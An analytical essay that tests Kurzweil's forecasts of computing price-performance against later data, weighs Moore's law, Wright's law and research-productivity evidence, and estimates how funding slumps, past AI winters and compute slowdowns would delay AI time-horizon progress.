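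Two sources support that figure. In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil put the latest machine on his chart at 135 billion calculations per second per constant dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is 74 times too few. An independent table in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists graphics cards and AI chips at between 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000, which is 80 to 200 times too few. The price of Google's chip is an estimate, because Google rents it out rather than selling it. Inflation since 2005 explains less than a factor of two of the shortfall. The count also favors Kurzweil, since nearly all the entries use eight-bit numbers, which are much less precise than those in conventional scientific computing.

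His 2005 curve had already passed the level of 1.35 × 10^14 in 2017, so after 18 years the hardware was about six years behind. It will take longer than six years to make up the difference, because real progress is slower than the curve:

| Growth from 2023 onward | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (Kurzweil's 2024 book) | 2031 |
| 49% a year (AI chips since 2023, Epoch AI) | 2034 |
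| Doubling every 2.1 years (machine-learning processors, Epoch AI) | 2036 |

The 49% figure is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Performance per dollar grew unevenly, barely changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling. The slowest rate is from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil said a newer Nvidia chip offers half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. At that rate, $1,000 would still buy only a twentieth of the computing power predicted for 2023.

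Most of the error in Kurzweil's forecast comes from assuming double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. His curve climbs about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but by his own later count the real gain since 2005 was 11,200-fold. Steady exponential growth at the average rate Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistors gives 8,100-fold over 18 years. Transistor prices are not quite the same as calculations per dollar, so the close match is partly luck, but a forecast of steady exponential growth would still have been much more accurate than Kurzweil's.

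He also made a more cautious forecast in the same book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs as $1,000 buying about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The curve in the appendix gives more than ten times that for 2030. If price-performance doubles every 16 months from its 2023 level, it will not reach even the cautious figure until about 2036. According to Letters from Prometheus, the 2024 book gives no new numerical forecasts of price-performance.

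### Faster than exponential?

Kurzweil had good grounds for believing in acceleration. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on six long series. These cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured with and without accounting for cost. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. Like Jurvetson's chart, the series include only record-setting machines.

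The team fitted a flexible curve,

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

which becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero. If λ is negative, each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which is hyperbolic growth. The estimate of λ was negative for all six series, by a statistically significant margin. Steady exponential growth did not fit the long record.

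It is much less clear what should replace it. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of straight lines that meet at a break. The broken line scored best on five of the six series, but by too little to establish which model is best. They found the dates at which the hyperbolic curves reach infinity far too uncertain to be useful, and warned that a curve that fits past data well may predict badly.

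An exponential with a single break and a double exponential nearly coincide over the historical data, then diverge widely. For a forecaster, this matters more than the rejection of the plain exponential. Slow growth before the Second World War followed by faster growth after it would look like acceleration over the whole record, even if the growth rate had been constant since 1945. The single break implies steady exponential growth from here on, while the double exponential implies ever shorter doubling times. Price-performance data from 2005 to 2023 went against the double exponential.

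### Which trend?

The comparison so far uses calculations per dollar. People who cite Moore's law often mean a different measure, and whether the trend survived depends on which measure they mean.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi shows how the meaning of Moore's Law changed. It began as a statement about the number of components on the chips that were cheapest to make, then became one about the most complex chips, then about processing power, and then about the price of computing. It also acquired a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore denied ever having proposed. Each version is a different claim, so evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

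Tuomi then tested the simplest version against transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 processor appeared in the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. If it had doubled every 18 months from 2,250 in 1971, a chip in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4, which had 42 million. If it had doubled every two years, the difference would have been only about 10 million.

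He also objected to how the points were plotted. Engineers could obtain a 16-kilobit memory chip in 1976, but its sales did not peak until around 1983, so an author could place it anywhere in that seven-year range. Much of the growth in transistor counts in the late 1990s came from putting memory on the same chip as the processor. This change took one version of Intel's Celeron from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months.

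*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Lila Rieber and a co-author, quotes Kurzweil's 2003 reply to Tuomi. Kurzweil compared the computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with a $2,000 machine he had recently bought, which was 4,000 times as fast. If Tuomi were right, he said, these computers "never really existed". He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

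Rieber's post traces the quarrel between Tuomi and Kurzweil to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly, for growth with a constant doubling time, and Kurzweil used loosely, for enormous growth. If "several million" means three million, Kurzweil's comparison of two computers implies a six-million-fold gain in 36 years, or a doubling about every 19 months. That is enormous progress, but any two points lie on some exponential curve, so they can't show whether the rate was steady, and a predicted date depends on whether it is. For example, a million-fold gain takes 30 years if doublings take 18 months each, and 40 years if they take 24.

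Soon afterwards the measures diverged for physical reasons. Engineers had long been able to lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, so chips could run faster without using more power per square millimetre. This is known as Dennard scaling, and the Google chip designer Norm Jouppi dates its end to around 2004. After that, faster clocks would have made chips too hot.

Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, stopped growing exponentially that year. Kurzweil's 2005 book contains a projection of clock speed to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, and Rieber notes in a post that actual speeds fell far short of it. Growth in single-thread speed, the rate at which a processor gets through one sequence of instructions, slowed as well, though designers could still get more work out of each step. The number of transistors per chip kept growing because manufacturers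 used the extra transistors to put several processors side by side. Calculations per dollar also kept rising, but only programs that can split their work into parallel pieces get the full benefit. Neural networks can do this very well, so calculations per dollar, the measure Kurzweil and Jurvetson chose, is a sensible one for AI.

Calculations per dollar still leaves out memory, from which a processor must fetch its numbers. Epoch AI finds that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI hardware double only about every four years, half as fast as calculations per dollar. The fall in memory prices had slowed earlier. DRAM chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades, but their capacity only doubled between 2006 and 2010.

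Hard disks are the most difficult case for the claim that shocks have no lasting effect on exponential trends. Their cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat for the next few years. Some companies that had counted on the old trend struggled to offer their services at the prices they had planned. It's hard to say how much of the later flatness was due to the floods and how much to easy improvements running out.

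### S-curves and their successors

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to extrapolating exponentials at all. He argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, and that what looks like an exponential is only the early part of that curve.

A technology on the standard S-curve falls below its initial exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its limit it has reached, so it is 10% below at 10% of the limit and 50% below at half. If the early doubling time is two years, going from 10% to 50% of the limit takes about six years. On a chart where individual machines scatter around the line by a factor of roughly three, nobody would notice the bend until the technology had reached well over half its limit. We can therefore learn very little about how far away the limit is from a line that has stayed straight for decades.

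Kurzweil replies that the technologies on his chart succeed one another, each following its own S-curve. The history since 1945 supports him, and the succession has continued since he first described it. When improvement in general-purpose processors slowed after 2004, graphics processors and then dedicated AI chips replaced them at the top of the chart.

But a succession of technologies produces a smooth line only if each successor arrives on time, and an S-curve doesn't guarantee that. By Nordhaus's figures, nothing better than the mechanical tabulator of 1907 appeared for 35 years. Nothing has yet restored the old growth rate of clock speed.

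The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, gives another reason why successors may come late. While ordinary chips improved on schedule, there was little to gain from designing anything radically different. Conventional chips overtook the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, both offshoots of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, and Japan's fifth-generation computer project before these radically different designs could succeed. Graphics processors, the successor that now matters most for AI, succeeded because video games needed more speed than ordinary processors could deliver.

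Brooks also explains why shrinking must stop. Halving a component's area shrinks its length and width by about 29%, so 25 halvings make each nearly 5,800 times smaller. Engineers could keep using less material to carry a signal because a digital circuit only has to detect whether the signal is present. He compares this to repeatedly halving a pile of sand, and says the piles are now down to a single grain. Chip designers can still gain from better layouts and more specialised circuits, but those gains follow different S-curves with their own limits, which can't be predicted from the earlier curves.

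### The predictions of 1999

Kurzweil also forecast what people would do with this computing power. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, makes detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers from the online forum LessWrong have graded both sets.

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided Kurzweil's text about 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, though some didn't rate every prediction. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers judged 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 as correct in one version and 127 of 147 in another.

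Thirty-four volunteers used the same scale to rate 105 predictions for 2019, making more than 3,000 judgements. The result was clearly worse, with 24% accurate and 67% false, according to Letters from Prometheus. Five predictions were judged plainly false by everyone who rated them. One of these was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through lenses.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Nobody knows what another well-informed forecaster writing in 1999 would have scored, and many of the predictions aren't independent, since one belief about cheap hardware can lead to a dozen of them. Some are also much bolder than others. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, and his next prediction was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Getting the second one right would show little foresight.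 A score of 42% may be quite good for a list with many bold claims, but it is well below the accuracy he claims for himself.

Letters from Prometheus says that many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, but the evidence is thin, as it seems to come from a forum discussion and not a second round of grading. If this is right, Kurzweil tends to get the direction right but the date too early, as he did with his hardware forecast for 2023. One exception is his prediction that carbon nanotubes would be common in computer circuits by 2019, since chipmakers still use silicon. Some of his software predictions for 2019 did better. A commenter on Armstrong's post who skimmed that list in 2020 noted that speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation had come true, though only in the previous few years.

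Some predictions came true late for reasons other than the price of hardware. Two of the 2019 predictions were that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. The volunteers marked both false, but both came true the following year, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. The technology had been good enough for about a decade, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

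## Does progress in computing depend on money?

Remote meetings did not become common until there was demand for them, although the technology was ready. Hardware depends on demand more directly, because somebody has to pay for the research and the factory before the next chip can be made. The acceleration Kurzweil predicts comes from the term for money in his own equations, although he disagrees that hardware depends on demand in this way.

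### Kurzweil's equations

In the simpler of the two models in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, computing power per unit of cost, V, and knowledge of how to build computers, W, feed each other:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so

W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil considers the first equation conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it.

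The doubling time here is constant. To make it shrink, as it does in his data, Kurzweil's fuller model brings in the growing resources that society spends on computing, N:

N = c₃ × e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is double exponential growth:

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

These equations imply that a funding pause would affect progress, because the percentage growth rate of knowledge equals c₁c₂N and is therefore proportional to resources, N. If resources halve, the growth rate halves and the doubling time becomes twice as long. At the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil reported in 2005, the gain over ten years is about 1,000-fold, but with half the resources it is 32-fold. If resources stop growing, growth remains exponential but its percentage rate stops rising, and if resources fall to zero, progress stops.

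Kurzweil's claim that economies recover quickly after a slump does not answer the objection, because it still requires the money to return. He also has a second derivation of double exponential growth that leaves out N, the money spent on computing. It relies on a network effect in which each user gains something proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, which adds a term W × log W to the growth of knowledge. But the network needs computers and cables that someone has to buy, so leaving money out of the equation amounts to assuming a steady supply of it.

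### Eighteen times as many researchers

In Kurzweil's second model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to N. Many economic theories of growth similarly assume that a technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people researching it. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on crops, medicines, companies and computer chips, and it failed in nearly all of them. For chips, the paper found that doubling the number of transistors every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

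In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing it by the wages of highly educated workers. The result depends on which spending counts as research on Moore's law. Their narrowest measure for the whole industry gives an 8-fold rise between 1971 and 2014, and their broadest gives a 26-fold rise. They also assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout. Tuomi's transistor counts suggest that this rate is too high, but slower progress would mean that each researcher achieved even less.

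If Kurzweil's equation were right, 18 times the resources should have produced 18 times the growth rate. The growth rate stayed about the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore prefer an equation in which improvements get harder to find as a technology advances:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For chips they estimate β at 0.2, since research productivity fell about 7% a year while density grew 35% a year. (These rates are logarithmic, so 35% a year means doubling every two years.) The estimate is 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. So research money produces more progress in chips than in any other field they measured, which helps explain why the industry attracted so much of it.

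The equation also makes it possible to work out what a cut would do. Suppose that research effort has been growing 7% a year, as it did on average, and then something changes:

| Research effort | Growth of chip density at once | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years behind the old trend after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 7% a year | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Stops growing | 35% | 21% | 15% | 7.5 |
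| Halves, then grows 7% a year | 17.5% | 23% | 28% | 6.8 |
| Halves for three years, then returns to its old path | 17.5% | 37% | 36% | 0.4 |

The last row supports Kurzweil's view. A short budget cut leaves the industry about 1.4 years behind when it ends, but the industry then makes up most of that gap because it has not yet used up the easier improvements. The second row counts against his view, because progress slows even when budgets merely stay flat. Straight-line growth in chips has required exponential growth in research, and an investor who sees only the straight line may think that progress sustains itself.

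These numbers come from extrapolating an equation fitted to 43 years in which research effort rose enormously. Nobody has observed what happens to Moore's law when the whole industry cuts research for a decade, so the table is only a guide to the size of the effect.

A defender of the chart might say that the trend itself produces the extra researchers, because revenue from better chips pays for research on the next ones. This is probably true. Bloom and colleagues similarly propose that chips have so many uses that demand for better ones makes the rising cost of research worth paying. On this account, chip sales fund the trend for as long as customers keep buying.

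### Wright's law against Moore's law

Money pays for production as well as research, and manufacturers may learn by producing. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that the cost of building a given aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. Wright's law in its general form holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

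cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω

The exponent ω is negative, about −0.85 for transistors, so each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 44%. Under Moore's law in its loose sense, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much factories produce.

In ordinary times, the two laws make the same prediction. Cumulative production of transistors grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.58 a year. Under Wright's law, costs should fall at 0.85 times that rate, or 0.49 a year. The rate measured directly, without using production data, is 0.50. When production grows exponentially, a cost that depends on it also falls exponentially with time. One bad year makes little difference because it hardly changes cumulative production.

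In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two laws as forecasting tools, using Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting method on 51 of the same 53 technologies. They supplied Wright's law with the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have, but it still did only slightly better. The two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The researchers also showed algebraically that the expected errors are identical if production grows at a constant rate.

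Given this near-tie, a forecast of business as usual may as well use time alone, and Lafond and colleagues recommend this as the simpler method. But the comparison provides almost no evidence about a slump. Nearly all the technologies in it had smoothly growing production, and the team dropped one, the electric range, because its production did not grow. The laws' forecasts differ only when production stalls, which a funding pause might cause.

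More production may make a technology cheaper, but production may also rise because cheaper things sell better. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these two effects, and they cite other researchers who found technologies improving substantially before anyone had produced them in quantity.

### What wartime factories showed

Separating the two laws requires a case in which production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost, such as the Second World War. The US military ordered what it needed at the front, whatever the price, and later cut its orders as those needs changed.

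*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, and changes in unit cost for more than 500 military products. One record covers a Ford armoured car. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring. The labour hours needed per car kept falling more or less steadily, even as output declined. This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

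Across all their data, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the particular product and half to the passage of time. The split varies widely between products, and experience hardly affected the cost of some. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when the plant scaled down production, but that result did not hold for the larger collection.

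Here is what the different views would mean for transistors over five years, using the estimates above. The last column assumes that the wartime split of half and half applies to chips, which nobody has shown:

| Production of transistors | Fall in cost if only time matters | If only production matters | If each contributes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 79% a year | 12-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
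| Stays at today's level | 12-fold | 3.2-fold | 6.2-fold |
| Halves and stays there | 12-fold | 2.1-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Stops | 12-fold | none | 3.5-fold |

Even the second row describes a severe slump. Each new generation of chips carries more transistors, so factories would have to make fewer and fewer chips to keep the number of transistors constant. A mild recession would fall between the first and second rows.

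The half that depends on time is the best evidence for Jurvetson's view that innovation is exogenous to the economy, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. "Time" in such a study covers everything outside the production of the particular product, including ideas from other industries and better training and institutions, and most of those also had to be paid for. A product can therefore keep getting cheaper when its own orders slump, but that improvement can still slow if spending falls everywhere at once.

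### Two winters for AI, and none for hardware

AI research has been through such slumps in its own orders. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates two long ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

AI research suffered more in Britain than in the United States in the 1970s. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of the field for a British government research council in 1973, and AI research in Britain shrank considerably afterwards. In the United States, most of the money came from the military research agency DARPA. Congress had restricted the armed forces in 1969 to research with a direct military use, and DARPA began to ask for quicker results. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand speech. It cancelled a planned second five years because some of its managers thought the systems had missed their targets.

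The American AI winter was milder than its name suggests, and researchers lost more freedom than funding. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's funding for the three leading AI centres, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not fall much under the new regime.

In the late 1980s, by contrast, the market for Lisp machines collapsed after funding for AI had grown. DARPA had announced the Strategic Computing Program in 1983, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years, and private investors followed. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. New companies sold Lisp machines, which were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of the leading manufacturer, Symbolics, attributes the collapse to ordinary workstations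 from companies like Sun, because programmers had found ways to run Lisp on them that were "good enough for most purposes". His post is quoted in lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007).

Federal support shrank only after the market had begun to decline. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online textbook chapter, puts DARPA's budget for AI and robotics below $31 million in 1989–90. That figure must cover a narrower category than the $187 million of DARPA spending that the National Research Council lists for 1988, so the two do not show how large the cut was. The online defence magazine War on the Rocks reports that DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing by the time the programme collapsed in 1993.

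None of this slowed the improvement of computers. The second AI winter fell entirely within 1985 to 1995, the decade of fastest progress in Nordhaus's record. AI accounted for too little of the demand for chips to matter. The federal government spent a few hundred million dollars a year on AI research, while chipmakers sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to offices, factories and households. Symbolics failed partly because spending by those other customers was improving ordinary computers so quickly.

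Speech recognition later benefited from the same improvement. James and Janet Baker worked on DARPA's speech programme as graduate students and joined IBM in 1975, as the programme was ending. Their program at IBM could recognise 1,000 words, but a mainframe took about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Late in 1993 they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech, and in 1997 they released a program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

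After DARPA stopped funding speech research, the hardware improved anyway, and the application arrived when the hardware was ready, as Kurzweil's argument requires. But money for the software also mattered. IBM kept speech research going after DARPA stopped, DARPA returned in 1984, and from 1986 it gave Dragon Systems a series of contracts. The Bakers never went two years without someone willing to pay for their work, so the case cannot show how such a gap would have affected it.

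### The slump of 2001

A slump among chipmakers' customers is a better test for hardware. When the internet and telecommunications boom ended, worldwide semiconductor sales fell by nearly a third, from about $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, and did not pass their old peak until 2004.

Chipmakers cut back on new factories but kept spending on research. In 2001, Intel's revenue fell from $33.7 billion to $26.5 billion, yet it spent $3.8 billion on research and development, only about 3% less than the year before. A company that skipped a generation of chips would have come out of the slump with nothing competitive to sell. The slump came in the middle of the second-fastest period in Nordhaus's record, 1995 to 2006.

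A glut can even improve the figures on Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's charts for a while, because the charts plot price-performance and manufacturers with unsold stock lower their prices. Memory chips, for example, were very cheap in 2001. The improvement cannot last, because companies that sell at a loss eventually stop investing, but it may hide the first year or two of damage.

Revenue fell by a third and recovered within three years, with no lasting effect visible in the data. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that slumps do not matter. It also fits the last row of the research table above, in which even halving research for three years does the industry little long-term harm, and research came nowhere near being halved in 2001.

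### Trends that ended

Other impressive trends have stopped when money or demand ran out. The Apollo programme took the United States from its first astronaut in space in 1961 to a landing on the Moon in 1969. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen to about 1% by 1975. The agency cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970 for lack of money, and after December 1972 nobody walked on the Moon for more than fifty years. The rockets worked and the engineers knew how to build more, but the US government, the only customer, had what it wanted and stopped paying for them.

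Passenger aircraft also stopped getting faster. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, they would have reached 2,700 by 1980 and 8,100 by 2002. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, reached about 2,200. But flying faster than sound burns far more fuel per passenger, and the noise kept Concorde from flying at full speed over most land. Congress ended funding for an American rival in 1971, and only fourteen Concordes entered airline service. Concorde retired in 2003, and airliners today fly at about the speed of the 707.

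Physical and financial limits on progress are hard to separate here. Bloom and colleagues mention aircraft speed as a field where further progress may get harder very quickly, so that β is large. Engineers overcame the difficulty once, but at a price few passengers would pay. Air travel overall kept getting cheaper because airlines invested in larger aircraft and more efficient engines. Progress would therefore appear to stop on a chart of kilometres per hour but not on one of passenger-kilometres per dollar.

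Computing survived losses of funding because many different kinds of customers wanted the next improvement. When DARPA lost interest in AI, banks still needed faster machines, and when telecommunications companies stopped buying, households still replaced their PCs. Better chips also made each calculation cheaper, so every generation had new uses and attracted new customers. Faster aircraft, by contrast, made each journey more expensive and lost customers, while the Moon programme had no customer besides the government.

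By this standard, today's AI hardware is less well protected than the hardware of 1988, because AI companies are no longer minor customers. Epoch AI's estimates for each type of AI chip add up to about $60 billion in sales in the last quarter of 2025, compared with less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. If AI companies stopped buying, gamers and scientists could not replace orders on that scale. Chips still have more kinds of buyer than Moon rockets did, and AI companies have paying customers of their own. But an AI slump would now also hurt the companies that make the newest hardware on the chart, which was not true in either AI winter.

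### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The chart also leaves out most of what has driven AI itself. Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, depends on how much computation a dollar buys and on how many dollars the developer spends. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks all three quantities:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Gain over five years at that rate | Share of the growth |
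|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar (AI chips, since 2023) | 1.49-fold | 7-fold | about a quarter |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5-fold | 525-fold | about three quarters |
| Training compute (leading language models, since 2020) | 5-fold | 3,100-fold | |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. The first two rates multiply to 5.2 rather than the 5 in the third row because they cover different years. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66 for the chip rate, which puts the contribution of cheaper hardware between about a fifth and a third.

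That 1.49 is almost the same as the rate on Jurvetson's chart, where a doubling every 22 months works out at 1.46-fold a year. In this respect, AI chips are continuing the century-long trend. Training compute has grown much faster because developers have spent much more. If budgets had stayed level from 2020 onward, a leading model's training compute would have grown about 10-fold by 2026 at the chart's rate, but it actually grew about 10,000-fold.

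Another breakdown by Epoch AI, for leading models since 2018, attributes the growth to three physical causes. Each year, the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Developers pay for the extra chips and time, and for some of the extra speed, because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 at about 5.5 times the price after inflation, which Epoch AI counts as 37 times the performance per dollar.

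The balance looks different for the industry as a whole, and it changes from year to year. By Epoch AI's estimates, spending on AI chips roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while computing power per dollar rose by only 23%. The following year, spending rose by about 63%, but computing power per dollar rose by 91% as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. In 2025, then, Kurzweil's trend of cheaper computation added more to the total computing power sold than extra spending did. But spending has contributed more over the whole period since 2023, and for the biggest training runs.

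The two parts are also connected. Nvidia developed its new generation because it expected to sell huge numbers, and large orders gave its suppliers both revenue and practice. A long freeze in spending would therefore remove the larger source of growth immediately and, if Wright's law or the research figures are any guide, gradually weaken the smaller one. Nvidia would have room to cut its prices in a slump, which would counteract this weakening for a time. Its customers pay a large margin over the cost of production, while Google pays something close to that cost for its own chips. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e offers more than twice the computing power per dollar of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025.

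People who expected the money to run out have been wrong so far. Early in the 2020s CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that training compute could not keep growing at the pace of the previous decade, because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large models were hard to spread across many processors. By CSET's figures, the compute used to train the largest models had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at 5-fold a year, which is only slightly slower. Investors paid more than CSET thought likely, and spending at some companies is still accelerating. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year.

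Forecasters who work with these trends say that they depend on continued investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models at the time of writing, "as long as investment keeps growing". The hardware for such a model would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the report lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why the trend might break.

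## How long would a funding slump delay AI now?

If investors lost confidence in AI, developers could buy less computing power. The delay would depend on how much less they could buy and how strongly AI's abilities depend on computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose a formula for that dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert, in hours, for an AI to complete it at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. How well time horizons measure useful ability is disputed.

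### From computing power to time horizons

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on a multiplier A for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

If a better algorithm gets the same result from half as many calculations, A doubles. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the calculations researchers use to try out ideas. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. This is much like the equation Bloom and colleagues fitted to computer chips, but with experiments in place of researchers. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute also grow in step, the two equations combine into

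growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

The paper's estimate of γ is 0.454, and its estimate of λ/β, from earlier work on OpenAI, is about 0.95. With the algorithms held fixed, ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. Running ten times the experiments eventually improves the algorithms too, which raises the total gain to about 7.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half the benefit of computing power therefore comes through research.

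To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, trained by nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit) once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level. The biggest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same body of text, which left the largest short of data for its size. Adjusting for this raised R-squared to 0.949.

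That is decent support for the first equation, though the Qwen time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks and METR's tests of Llama were less careful than usual. It doesn't support the second equation, because models trained with the same algorithms can't show how experiments improve algorithms. The history from 2019 to 2025 doesn't settle the matter either, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other.

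### Four years late, or seven

The forecasts use OpenAI's plans for spending on computing power up to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025. Under those plans, computing power keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028, then grows more slowly. In the model's forecasts, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. It reaches 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

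In this scenario, slower growth in a company's spending after 2028 is enough to push a date back by several years, even without a slump.

If human researchers also drive algorithmic progress, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, so that γ falls as compute grows, the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two. The second change in assumptions affects the results far more, but two model families are weak evidence for choosing between it and the main version.

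The model also assumes that AI can speed up AI research only through more compute. If AI systems can replace scarce researchers, progress could continue faster than the model predicts, although those systems also need chips.

Compute plans have grown since the paper appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. These figures don't test the paper's forecast, because the slowdown in it starts in 2028.

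Recent growth in time horizons is harder to reconcile with the model. Since 2024, the time horizons METR measures have doubled closer to every four months than every seven, which is about 8-fold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Compute growth has not sped up to match. Either each unit of compute now produces a larger gain, or something outside the model, such as new training methods, has been contributing. A slump would slow progress more than the model implies in the first case and probably less in the second.

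### What two bad years would cost

Suppose time horizons double every four months, and a slump halves the growth of compute for two years. If the growth of time horizons halves too, they double three times in those two years instead of six. Once growth returns to its old rate, the three missing doublings take four months each, so every later milestone arrives a year late.

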